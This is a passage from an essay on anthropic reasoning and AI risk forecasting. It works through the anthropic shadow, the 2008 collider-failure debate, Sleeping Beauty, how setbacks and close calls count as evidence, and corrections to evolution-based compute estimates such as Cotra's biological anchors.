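| Two planets, two years | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Very many planets, two years | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Very many planets, counting only people in the second year | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The last two rows follow from the same method. With very many planets, some will survive whatever the risk, so under SSA a person compares the share of all observers who live after the danger. If each planet survives with probability $s$, and $n_1$ people live on it before the danger and $n_2$ after it, that share is

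$$\frac{s\,n_2}{n_1 + s\,n_2}$$

The numerator is the ordinary evidence from survival. The denominator partly offsets it, because a safer universe contains more people and SSA makes each place in a larger population less likely. This offset is the doomsday argument again, and Trammell and Crisford both trace the remaining difference to it. In the Cold War example with very many planets, the odds for low risk fall from 90:1 to about 48:1. If ten times as many people lived before the war as after it, the odds fall only to 83:1.

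The full shadow appears only when $n_1$ is zero. One way to make it zero is to choose a reference class that leaves out everyone who lived before the danger. Crisford concludes that the argument of Ćirković and colleagues depends on this choice and on there being many inhabited planets. He finds the choice arbitrary and hard to define. For example, an alien might count as living at "the same point in history" as we do because her planet is 4.5 billion years old, because life there is 3.7 billion years old, or because her species has had language for 100,000 years. Ćirković and colleagues never mention a reference class. Crisford also points out that Ćirković's co-author Bostrom wrote elsewhere that sound anthropic conclusions should not depend much on the choice of reference class, and rejected the doomsday argument for that reason.

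In Brewer and colleagues' framework, the choice of reference class does not affect the conclusions as long as the class is at least as large as the group the question is about. For example, finding the fraction of people in the United Kingdom who are Welsh requires counting everyone in the country. By the same reasoning, a question about what share of observers live to see the end of a danger requires a class that includes people from both before and after it.

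But for ancient natural disasters, $n_1$ may be zero without any special choice of reference class. An asteroid that struck 100 million years ago came before there were observers on Earth, so even the class of all observers contains only people who live after it. Someone who accepts SSA and believes there are very many planets like ours would then get the full 5.5-fold bias. Brewer and colleagues find something similar for the origin of observers. If the universe has a million suitable sites, our existence is evidence only against hypotheses under which the chance per site is below roughly one in a million.

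In Finnveden's analysis, even this version of the shadow arises only if all the planets share the same unknown risk. If each planet has its own rate, most survivors will be on the safer planets, and survival is again ordinary evidence that one's own planet is safe. The shared-risk assumption suits vacuum decay, which depends on the laws of physics, better than eruptions, which depend on a planet's geology.

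Those who use SIA can ignore the problem. So can Thomas, who holds that people should match their beliefs to the known chances in normal situations and does not want ordinary reasoning about coins to depend on how many people a coin toss might create. The dispute therefore depends on whether one accepts SSA. Finnveden, who supplied the best counterexample, considers SSA unreasonable himself.

The choice affects published estimates. Thomas recalculated Tegmark and Bostrom's limit on vacuum decay from the fact that none has happened here in 13.7 billion years. He found an average wait of at least 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence, compared with their 2.5 billion. He also defends a simple calculation from the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. Surviving that long is a million times more likely if the natural extinction risk is one in 100 million per year than if it is about one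 in 14,000. Thomas counts all 200,000 years, although Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who first made this calculation, worried that part of that time might not count because a species needs a long history before it can study its own past.

### What survival so far implies about AI

AI is a poor candidate for an anthropic shadow because tens of billions of people lived before anyone built a capable AI system. Our survival so far should therefore count almost fully as evidence about the risk, even under SSA with many planets. The exception is if survivors go on to have an enormous number of descendants. The total number of observers, which SSA divides by, then grows almost in proportion to the chance of survival, and most of the evidence disappears, but only for someone who also accepts the doomsday argument.

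Granting that survival is evidence still leaves open what it is evidence of. Humanity might have avoided an AI catastrophe because AI is progressing slowly and has not reached a dangerous level, or because AI is safe even at that level, or for both reasons. Suppose the four combinations of fast or slow and dangerous or safe are equally likely at first. Suppose also that AI could have killed everyone by now only if it was both fast and dangerous, and that in that case it would have done so with probability one half. Survival changes the four probabilities from 25% each to these:

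| | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 14% | 29% |
| Slow | 29% | 29% |

The probabilities that AI progress is slow and that AI is safe have both risen from 50% to 57%, so survival alone doesn't favor either explanation. A forecaster who takes survival as a sign of long timelines rather than safety has assumed that AI is dangerous, and one who draws the opposite conclusion has assumed that progress is fast.

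Measurements of AI capability can separate the two, as the count of heads does in Barking Dog. Once a forecaster knows how capable AI systems have become, her survival is no further evidence about their capability. In the table's fast case, survival is then evidence only for safety, whose probability rises from 50% to 67%. In the slow case, survival was guaranteed, so the probability of safety stays at 50%. Survival gives her no further reason to lengthen her timeline in either case.

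Our survival may be weak evidence even for safety, because its strength depends on how likely a catastrophe was. If fast and dangerous AI had a 2% chance of killing everyone by now, survival raises the probability of safety, given fast progress, from 50% to only 50.5%. Anyone who believes that only systems well beyond today's could cause extinction should hardly update.

Supervolcano also assumes that the danger is the same in every generation, which is roughly reasonable for volcanoes but wrong for AI. Tegmark and Bostrom said that their limit does not cover disasters that are impossible until people develop a certain technology. Ćirković and colleagues likewise thought that deep history is generally little guide to hazards that humans create. Our survival in the centuries before computers is no evidence that AI is safe, because AI did not exist then.

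Some writers use the anthropic shadow to make predictions. *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025) accepts it for the sake of argument and infers that a war or bioterrorist attack that sets AI back would be more likely. That inference requires much more than a gap in the historical record. Whether setbacks can be signs of averted disaster is a separate question.

To use survival as evidence about AI, a forecaster has to estimate how likely a catastrophe would have been in each year she counts if AI were dangerous. If she thinks the chance was 1% a year for ten years, and would have been zero if AI were safe, then surviving all ten years favours safety by about 1.1 to 1.

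## Judge whether a run of setbacks points to disasters narrowly missed

Survival is evidence that a danger was small, but survivors usually also know something about how they survived. If accidents kept interrupting the dangerous activity, they may suspect that the accidents saved them. In 2008, people argued over this suspicion in the case of a particle accelerator.

### The collider question

In September 2008, a mechanical failure stopped the Large Hadron Collider soon after physicists first switched it on. A few people had feared that its collisions would create a black hole or something else that would destroy the Earth. Online commenters joked that of course it had broken down, since otherwise nobody would be here to notice. In *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked how many times the collider would have to fail, perhaps 10, 20 or 50, before this explanation deserved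 to be taken seriously.

Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, adapted the question from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who asked how many times a coin must come up heads before you believe it is fixed. Your answer shows how likely you thought a fixed coin was to begin with. Two heads should convince only someone who was already suspicious, but anyone should be convinced by the time there have been 100.

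A commenter named Davis worked out an answer. He put the odds that the collider was deadly at a billion to one against, and the chance that such delicate equipment would fail for innocent reasons at one in five. If the collider was deadly, he reasoned, failure was the only thing anyone could observe, so its probability was close to 1. Each failure then multiplies the odds of danger by five. If $O$ is the initial odds against danger and $f$ is the chance of an innocent failure, the number of failures needed to reach even odds is

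$$n = \frac{\log O}{\log (1/f)}$$

which here comes to 13. Anders Sandberg, one of the originators of the anthropic shadow, got about 30 clear and unrelated mishaps from his own calculation, which allowed for some foul play.

Yudkowsky's answer, in the follow-up *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, was about 20 failures if each had a 50% chance of happening anyway. That implies a prior of about one in a million, since $2^{20}$ is roughly a million. But he would much rather have run the collider than pressed a button with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, so that prior seemed too pessimistic. It also seemed too optimistic, because he doubted that he could make a million statements as confident as "the collider is safe" and be wrong only once. He did not know which of the three judgments to give up.

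### What a failure tells you

The exercise does expose people's priors, but Davis's formula contains a mistake, which another commenter, simon2, spotted. The chance that a magnet breaks doesn't depend on what the collider would have done had it worked. Suppose, to keep the numbers readable, that the chance of danger is one in 1,000 and the chance of failure is one in five. A million worlds like ours would then divide up as follows:

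| | Collider fails | Collider works |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 200 | 800 (all destroyed) |
| Safe | 199,800 | 799,200 |

Of the 200,000 worlds where the collider fails, 200 are dangerous. That is one in 1,000, the same as before anyone built it.

Davis was right that survivors in dangerous worlds are five times as likely to see a failure as survivors in safe ones, but he wrongly applied that factor to the original odds of one in 1,000. Only about one surviving world in 5,000 is dangerous, because most dangerous worlds did not survive. Seeing a failure multiplies this by five, back to one in 1,000. Thomas found the same cancellation in his supervolcano example.

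The economist Robin Hanson came round to simon2's position. Yudkowsky admitted that he had been using self-sampling (SSA) without self-indication (SIA), and added, "I know it's wrong but I don't have any better approach to take". SSA doesn't quite lead to Davis's answer either. If very many planets build colliders under the same laws of physics, with $n_1$ people living on each before the test and $n_2$ on each survivor afterwards, a failure favours danger by a factor of

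$$\frac{n_1 + n_2}{n_1 + f n_2}$$

This factor equals Davis's five only if $n_1$ is zero. With ten times as many people before the test as after it, it is 1.08.

Even someone who accepted Davis's factor would have to compare danger with other explanations. One commenter thought a secret group of cranks was more likely to sabotage the collider to save the world than the collider was to destroy it. Another mentioned a design flaw that would stop it from ever working. Either explanation would make failure as certain as danger supposedly does, so no number of failures could change its odds relative to danger. If sabotage starts out 1,000 times as probable as danger, it is still 1,000 times as probable after a hundred breakdowns.

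### Sleeping Beauty and the setbacks of 2021

Harlan's post about AI's bad luck, *Are coincidences clues about missed disasters?*, tried to settle the same question with a probability puzzle. Sleeping Beauty agrees to an experiment. On Sunday the experimenters put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, she doesn't know what day it is, and they ask her for the probability that the coin landed heads.

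Halfers answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she has learned nothing she didn't expect. Thirders answer 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads.

In Harlan's adaptation, heads stands for a world where a catastrophe leaves nobody to wake on Tuesday, and tails for a world where Tuesday is safe. Beauty then learns that it is Monday. A halfer had assigned 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the two tails wakings. With Tuesday ruled out, she gets

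$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{Monday}) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/4} = \frac{2}{3}$$

A thirder had assigned 1/3 to each of the three wakings, so she ends at 1/2, the same as the chance of the coin. Harlan is a thirder and was therefore mostly unworried. Harlan thought a halfer should watch for strings of coincidences as a warning.

The post attributes the thirder's reasoning to SSA, which reverses standard usage. Under SSA, Beauty imagines drawing a world first and then a waking within it, which gives the halfer's answers of 1/2 at first and 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday. SIA gives the thirder's answers. Harlan got 1/2 from SSA by narrowing the reference class to Monday wakings once Beauty knows the day. Double-halfers answer 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday, and a commenter on the post believed that most halfers now hold this position. According to Thomas, double-halfers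 deny that merely learning where or when you are can be evidence about how the coin fell.

But the halfer's jump to 2/3 is the doomsday argument again and has nothing to do with missed disasters. On Monday the danger is still ahead, and Beauty hasn't survived anything. She raises her estimate of catastrophe because she finds herself early, and early wakings make up a larger share of a history that ends soon. Changing the number of later wakings confirms this. If tails led to nine wakings on Tuesday instead of one, the halfer would go to 10/11, although nothing about Monday or the coin had changed. Harlan took the extra wakings to represent a rarer rescue, but they represent a larger future population.

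In the Sleeping Beauty version of the question about past survival, Beauty wakes on Tuesday and wonders how heavily the coin was loaded towards heads. This has the same structure as the Cold War example, where SSA and SIA led to the same answer. Halfers and thirders would therefore agree too, so Harlan didn't need to solve the puzzle.

The adapted story also can't show what a setback would mean, because nothing happens in it on Monday that could have prevented the catastrophe.

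### A setback with numbers

Suppose the danger from AI over some period is either high or low, with equal prior odds. A major setback, such as a chip shortage, has a 20% chance in either case. If the danger is low, humanity certainly survives. If it is high, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving when there is a setback and a 10% chance when there isn't. These numbers are invented, and they give the setback a very large protective effect.

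| | High danger | Low danger |
|---|---|---|
| Setback, humanity survives | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.20 |
| No setback, humanity survives | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Humanity survives, either way | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Someone who starts with a 50% probability of high danger lowers it to 19% if she learns only that humanity survived, because the probability of survival is 0.24 under high danger and 1.00 under low danger. If she then learns that there was a setback, she raises it to 44%, because the probability of surviving and having a setback is 0.16 under high danger and 0.20 under low danger. If she learns instead that there was no setback, she lowers it from 19% to 9%.

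A survivor who discovers that a shortage held AI back should become more worried, and in this example her estimate more than doubles, to 44%. That is still below the 50% from before the period began, since bad luck for AI cannot make AI look more dangerous than it did then. Surviving is very reassuring if AI advanced at full speed but only slightly reassuring if AI was held back, so learning of the setback takes away most of the reassurance without adding a new reason for fear.

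The collider is the extreme case because a failure guarantees survival, while a working machine guarantees destruction if it is dangerous. Learning that it failed therefore removes all the reassurance that survival gave, and the probability that the collider is dangerous returns to its prior value.

A run of setbacks doesn't change this. If the period in the table is a year, and the same unknown danger applies for three years with a setback in each, the odds of high danger are $0.8^3$, or about 0.51 to 1. That is a probability of 34%, lower than after one such year, because three easy tests are harder to pass than one. (Three setbacks in three years would have a chance of only 0.8% if they were independent, so it would be worth checking the assumed rate too.)

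It is easy to make mistakes here because few people write down a prior before the period begins. A forecaster who puts the probability of high danger at 50% may have already allowed for humanity's survival. If she has not yet taken the setback into account, she should multiply her odds by the ratio of its probability among survivors under high danger (2/3) to that under low danger (1/5). That raises her estimate to 77%, which is still below her original prior, since she must have started at 81% to be at 50% after allowing for survival. But if her 50% came from reading the news, it probably reflects the setback already, and multiplying would count it twice.

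The claim that setbacks cannot raise the probability of high danger above the prior assumes that they are equally likely whether danger is high or low. But danger itself causes some setbacks. A laboratory may shelve a model after alarming safety tests, or a government may restrict chips because its experts are frightened. If high danger raised the chance of a setback from 20% to 40%, the comparison would be 0.32 to 0.20, and the probability of high danger would be 62%. This is ordinary evidence, and an observer with no stake in the outcome would draw the same conclusion. A chip shortage that began with a pandemic and a cryptocurrency boom gives no such evidence, because neither cause depends on how dangerous AI is.

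Close calls are different from setbacks for the same reason. *Anthropics made easy?* treats humanity's survival of the Cold War as obvious evidence that it was less dangerous, while *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* argues that the lucky coincidences of the nuclear age suggest that there are many worlds that were not so lucky. Survival is evidence of lower danger, but a false alarm that nearly starts a war is more likely when the danger of war is high. Suppose such an alarm has a 60% chance under high danger and 20% under low, and humanity survives it 80% of the time under high danger and always under low. Surviving such an alarm raises the probability of high danger from 50% to 71%, and this calculation doesn't assume that other worlds exist.

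For AI, a close call would be something like a system nearly causing a catastrophe before somebody stopped it. None of the events on the 2021 list was anything like that.

### Guardian angels

Very long runs of failures still seem to be evidence of something. If a collider thought to have a 20% failure rate broke down 100 times in a row, hardly anyone would stick with their prior. But the natural conclusion would be that the failure rate isn't 20% and that something is stopping the machine.

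Christopher King, who has argued on LessWrong against reasoning from the anthropic shadow, calls such a cause an "anthropic angel", meaning anything that protects people from death. It might be a saboteur, an alien, or an unknown law of nature. If several such causes would have made survival equally certain, survival supports them all equally, so we have to choose between them by how plausible each one was beforehand. In the collider's case, an incompetent contractor would be one of the more plausible causes.

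Someone who believes in the shadow grows more frightened with every rescue, because each one suggests another disaster barely avoided, while someone who believes in an angel has more reason to expect the next rescue. A commenter on *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* had made this point about the collider, arguing that if some force reliably stops machines that would destroy the universe, the reason to abandon the collider is that it will never work and is a waste of money.

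King adds that death has no special role in the argument. For example, a forgetful man who never loses his lucky fedora could say that the version of him wearing the hat was bound to see a history in which he kept it, and conclude that he is about to lose it. He would be more sensible to suspect that something, perhaps a friend, keeps returning it.

King also shows what it costs to ignore survival. A coin either always lands on "zero" or lands on "one" half the time, with equal prior odds. A "one" kills the player and ends the game. Before each toss she states a probability $p$ of "one", and a friend of hers receives

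$$1000\,\big(1 - (p - x)^2\big)$$

points, where $x$ is the result. The friend keeps the points even if she dies, so she does best by being accurate. After seven zeros, a player who thinks her survival uninformative still says 25%. Ordinary updating gives 1/258, because a fair coin would probably have killed her by then. If she plans her answers before the game, the 25% answer costs her friend about 30 points in expectation on the eighth toss alone. She would therefore never choose the shadow as a policy in advance, even if she found it tempting once the game had begun.

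The physicists Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya did propose something like an angel. They suggested that nature prevents machines from producing large numbers of Higgs particles, and cited as weak evidence that the US Congress had cancelled an earlier giant collider when its tunnel was a quarter built. They warned that the Large Hadron Collider might close "under mysterious circumstances". As a test, they proposed that the laboratory draw a card from a deck of 100 million hearts and one spade, and restrict or abandon the machine if the spade came up. This was a better test than a list of past accidents, because the coincidence was specified in advance and had a known probability. The test proved unnecessary. The collider went into operation, and in 2012 physicists announced that it had found the Higgs particle.

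### Quantum immortality

Another version of the idea involves no protector and relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Believers in quantum immortality infer that they will always find themselves in a branch where they survived, however strange the coincidences required. If AI were about to kill everyone, the branches with survivors would be the ones where chip factories kept failing.

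The branches in which factories fail are equally common whether or not AI kills everyone in the others. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's question, Benja Fallenstein compared this to a prison with 10,000 inmates. Each morning the guards take away nine-tenths of the remaining inmates at random. Some inmates believe that the guards free the people they take, and others believe that the guards shoot them. On the fourth day one prisoner is left. She has learned nothing about where the others went, even though the only living prisoner would have to be in the cell if the rest were shot. The guards would have left someone there in either case, and she had the same one-in-10,000 chance of being that person.

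The physicist Max Tegmark, in a passage that Harlan quotes, imagines a mechanism that kills half of all your copies every second. After 20 seconds about one in a million is left, and only one in two million of the second-long moments that your copies have lived through includes a memory of surviving that long. Under the strong self-sampling assumption, a survivor treats her present moment as a random draw from all of those moments. She should then reject the theory that she is in this experiment with 99.99995% confidence, even though the theory is true and correctly predicted that some copy would survive. In this example, the assumption leads survivors to reject quantum immortality.

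### A forecast from the shadow

The strong self-sampling assumption also underlies a prediction about AI timelines in Karlin's *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*. Karlin starts from the idea that futures full of observers outweigh histories that end early, and adds three conditions: advanced AI is inherently dangerous, it will arrive soon, and making it safe is hard. He argues that anyone who accepts all this must take seriously the possibility that, before the early 2030s, a catastrophe short of extinction will set AI back by years or decades. He suggests either a war between the United States and China, probably over Taiwan, that wrecks the supply of chips, or a bioterrorist attack linked to AI that makes the technology taboo worldwide.

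Karlin grants that his sampling assumption may be false, that AI may be safe or far off, and that waiting may be more dangerous than going ahead.

Karlin's first step is doubtful. For someone who knows she is living in the 2020s, the sampling assumption favours a history that ends soon, as in the doomsday argument, and SIA only returns her to the odds she started with. Karlin gets around this by counting people of our time who exist as simulations or memories in the minds of later beings. If a surviving civilisation relived our period nine times, there would be ten sets of people with our experiences instead of one, and someone using SIA would favour survival by 10 to 1. Under Karlin's own assumption, the odds would depend on the share of all future experience that consists of reliving the 2020s. The forecast therefore rests largely on a guess about how much our descendants will relive our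 period, whether for entertainment or research.

Even if the guess is right and humanity is certain to survive, a forecaster still wouldn't know how. King's point about angels applies here, since the probability of every route to survival rises in proportion to its prior probability.

| Outcome | Prior, mixed view | Given survival | Prior, if AI is near and hard to make safe | Given survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
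| War or bioterror delays AI | 5% | 10% | 5% | 71% |
| AI turns out safe | 30% | 60% | 1% | 14% |
| Agreement or slow progress | 15% | 30% | 1% | 14% |
| Extinction | 50% | 0% | 93% | 0% |

With the mixed view, complete certainty of survival only doubles the chance of a catastrophic delay, from 5% to 10%. The 71% figure is much higher because it comes from almost ruling out every other way to survive. The size of the effect therefore depends mostly on Karlin's three conditions, and a reader who doubts any of them should expect a much smaller effect.

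The argument also requires the delay to lead to the populous future that is supposed to explain it. Karlin guesses that a conventional war would delay AI by about five years. At about 130 million births a year, that adds some 650 million people, a tiny fraction of everyone who has lived so far. One commenter objected that the argument would need a delay of more like 1,000 years. Five years could be enough if people used them to make AI safe, but Karlin thinks such a catastrophe would bring on dark and conspiratorial politics and, in the worst case, centuries in which nobody works on the problem. Humanity would then face the same danger later, no better prepared. So by his own account, the event he predicts would be a poor way to produce the large future population that is supposed to make it likely.

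Another commenter complained that people who would laugh at the idea of souls protecting civilisation will consider it once somebody calls it anthropics. The complaint is rude, but it points to a practical problem, because one could draw up a list of signs like Karlin's for almost any decade. The signs he expects include "increasingly weird and unlikely events", populism and conspiracy theories, and he suggests that even Taiwan's rise as the centre of chipmaking may have been "programmed".

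The war is more specific, but many people expect one for ordinary reasons. Karlin cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus of a 13% chance of a war between the United States and China before 2035. Suppose the shadow theory, if true, would raise this to 50%. A war would then favour the theory by a little under 4 to 1, and someone who had given the theory a 1% chance would raise her estimate to about 4%. If 2035 arrives without a war, she should lower it to about 0.6%.

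## Correct estimates of AI's difficulty that rest on human evolution

Some forecasters reason from the evolution of human intelligence. They argue that because blind natural selection produced intelligence, engineers who know what they are looking for should be able to produce it too, with some bounded effort. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people achieved it.

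Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of this argument. The first is that if evolution found a design for intelligence without much luck, such designs can't be very rare, and engineers will probably find one before long. The second is that engineers with fast enough computers could rerun evolution by brute force. Both versions assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck, and our own existence is poor evidence for that.

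### What our own evolution can show

Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life produces it. Under either hypothesis, everyone who asks which hypothesis is true lives on a planet where evolution produced human-level intelligence.

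Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, every member of the class observes that intelligence evolved on its planet, whichever hypothesis is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1. In the Cold War example, survival was still evidence because people had lived before the danger as well as after it. Here the anthropic shadow applies in full, because no observers existed before intelligence evolved and the difficulty of finding a design is presumably much the same on every planet. This requires a universe so large, perhaps infinite, that observers would exist somewhere even if Hard Intelligence were true. With only $10^{22}$ planets, Hard Intelligence would almost certainly leave no observers anywhere, and our existence would refute it.

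SIA gives nearly the opposite answer. Non-hard Intelligence produces $10^{1000}$ times as many observers like us, so SIA favours it by that factor before considering any other evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, someone using SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. But SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution, because humans appeared 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed and see no aliens. If intelligence arose quickly everywhere, few observers would be in that position.

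Shulman and Bostrom grant that readers may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. Anyone who accepts SIA and gives some probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must also become certain that there are. People who reject SIA for such reasons have to look at the details of the evolutionary record.

### The timing of hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter proposed that intelligent life requires a series of steps, such as the origin of life itself, and that some of them are "hard", meaning unlikely to happen within the time a planet stays habitable. The selection effect prevents us from identifying the hardest steps by how long they took on Earth.

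Hanson illustrated the problem with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. We hear only about burglars who succeed. In one successful run Hanson gives, the three hardest locks took 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. A lock that would take a million years on average would take about as long in a successful run, because any burglar who spent most of the hour on one lock almost certainly failed to open the others.

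The general result takes a few lines to derive. Suppose $n$ steps must happen in order within a window of length $T$, and that step $i$ has a constant chance $\lambda_i$ per year of happening once the step before it is complete. The waiting times $t_1, \dots, t_n$ then have the joint probability density

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t_i} \approx \lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n \qquad \text{when } t_1 + \dots + t_n \le T$$

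The approximation holds because a hard step has a tiny $\lambda_i T$, so each exponential is close to 1. The right side doesn't contain the waiting times, which means that every way of dividing up the window is equally likely. Adding up all the successful cases gives the chance of completing every step in time:

$$P(\text{success by } T) \approx \lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n \, \frac{T^n}{n!}$$

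Dividing the density by this probability restricts attention to successes, and the $\lambda$s cancel, leaving only the number of steps. The $n$ waits and the time left over at the end are now $n+1$ interchangeable pieces that add up to $T$, so each has an expected length of $T/(n+1)$.

For example, suppose life needs two steps within a window of 6 billion years, and one would take 100 billion years on average and the other 100 trillion. On the rare planets where both happen in time, the expected dates are 2 billion and 4 billion years into the window, whichever step comes first.

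The timing is some evidence of how many hard steps there were, because the time left over is one of the pieces into which the steps divide the window. The chance that a successful planet completes all $n$ steps by time $t$ in a window of length $T$ is $(t/T)^n$. Suppose Earth's window is 5.5 billion years long, of which 1.1 billion remain.

| Hard steps | Expected time left (billion years) | Chance of at least 1.1 billion years left |
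|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.69 | 21% |
| 20 | 0.26 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2 in 10 billion |

Carter at first put the limit at about three steps, when astronomers expected life on Earth to have a longer future. After estimates of that future fell to about a billion years, he argued in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) that five steps fit best, or six if life began on Mars. So evolution probably did not depend on hundreds of improbable steps. But five steps with a chance of one in $10^{200}$ each would make intelligence as rare as Hard Intelligence requires, and they would leave the same record as five steps with a chance of one in ten each.

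Recent steps are a special case because AI engineers care most about what separates humans from other animals. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps and the fifth has only just happened, the chance that the fourth also fell within those 6 million years is about 0.5%. Erdil (2022), in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, makes the stronger suggestion that the whole transition from apes to humans was too quick to be a hard step. That follows only if the wait for the step began with apes. If much older animals already had everything the step required, the wait could have lasted hundreds of millions of years and happened to end in our lineage.

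The model also leaves out steps that evolution has only one chance to pass. Hanson distinguishes these from steps that evolution can keep attempting in *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*. A planet passes or fails a single-chance step at once, so the timing doesn't show how unlikely success was. Catastrophes can also undo a step by killing every organism that has made it, and Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall add this possibility to Carter's model in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*. With such catastrophes, successful planets would tend to be those that passed the vulnerable steps quickly, and the table would understate the number of such steps.

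There may have been no hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that each major transition had to wait until the Earth's surface became suitable for it. Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, replies that the steps are spread roughly evenly through Earth's history, with about the same interval remaining before Earth becomes uninhabitable, and that this would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps. The even spacing is weaker evidence for hard steps than Hanson suggests, because the hard-steps model makes only the expected intervals equal. With five steps in 5.5 billion years, the average interval is 0.92 billion years and the standard deviation is 0.77 billion, so the model predicts uneven spacing.

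### Crows and octopuses

The selection effect guarantees that every trait intelligence requires evolved at least once among our ancestors. Cases where these traits evolved more than once, or in animals outside our lineage, are better evidence of how easily they evolve, because the selection effect doesn't guarantee them.

Complex learning evidently did not need a unique accident once nervous systems existed, since it evolved in several separate lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and ravens separated from our line about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our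 line about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

Suppose a forecaster gives Hard Intelligence a 50% chance, split equally between three places where the great barrier could lie: before nervous systems, between nervous systems and crows, or between crows and humans. Clever animals evolved repeatedly, which rules out the second. Her probability for Hard Intelligence then falls from 50% to 40%, and her probability of a barrier somewhere after nervous systems, the kind most likely to trouble engineers, falls from 33% to 20%.

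Even that may be too generous. Crow and octopus brains might work in a way that does not scale up, much as a chess program can beat any human at chess without being a step towards general intelligence. These animals also inherited nervous systems, and perhaps some less visible advantage, from a common ancestor. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

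No other species on Earth has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that the last stretch of evolution towards it is hard. The first species to get there tends to occupy the niche and drive out its rivals, and humans outlasted every other hominin. Most civilisations would therefore be alone on their planet even if the last stretch were easy.

### Evolution as an estimate of effort

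Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, brought the brute-force version of the argument into AI forecasting with her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She asked when developers could afford enough computation to train a transformative AI, meaning one with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. She used biology to guess how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations) the training would need with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes her six "anchors".

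| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain, from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, short tasks | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium tasks | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, long tasks | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| All nervous systems in evolutionary history | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

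The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, quotes her calculation for evolution. Nervous systems have existed for about $10^{16}$ seconds. She assumed that on average $10^{21}$ animals were alive at a time, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm, or $10^4$ FLOP per second:

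$$10^{16} \times 10^{21} \times 10^{4} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}$$

Shulman and Bostrom's earlier estimate, based on counting neurons instead, works out at roughly $3 \times 10^{38}$ to $3 \times 10^{51}$ FLOP, depending on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. They thought engineers could cut this by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), because evolution was not a search for intelligence and much of the selection was for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. They could not say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

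Cotra's calculation covers the history of one planet, on which evolution succeeded, and does not adjust for planets where it failed. A commenter on Sempere's post believed that she had considered this bias but left it out of the report. However, a comment on the same post quotes her as writing that the evolution hypothesis should give substantial weight to needing more computation than all the animals in that history performed, and her 10% reserve also allows for that possibility.

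A simple correction would divide the compute estimate by the chance that evolution succeeds. If one planet in $10^{20}$ produces a civilisation, a figure Erdil takes from a model of Hanson's, reliable success would require simulating $10^{20}$ planets, for a total of $10^{61}$ FLOP. But when there are several hard steps, one long run needs far less compute than many short ones. The chance of completing $n$ hard steps in time $T$ grows as $T^n$, so a run ten times longer multiplies the chance by $10^n$. The correction is then about $20/n$ orders of magnitude, which is 20 for one hard step, 4 for five and 2 for ten.

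Erdil's figure probably overcorrects for AI, since it includes every hard step since the planet formed, and engineers do not have to repeat the origin of life. If five steps are scattered over the past 4.4 billion years, an average of only 0.7 fall within the 600 million years since the first neurons. But the one in $10^{20}$ chance is a guess, and in an infinite universe the true chance could be far smaller. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, put the correction at between zero and six orders of magnitude.

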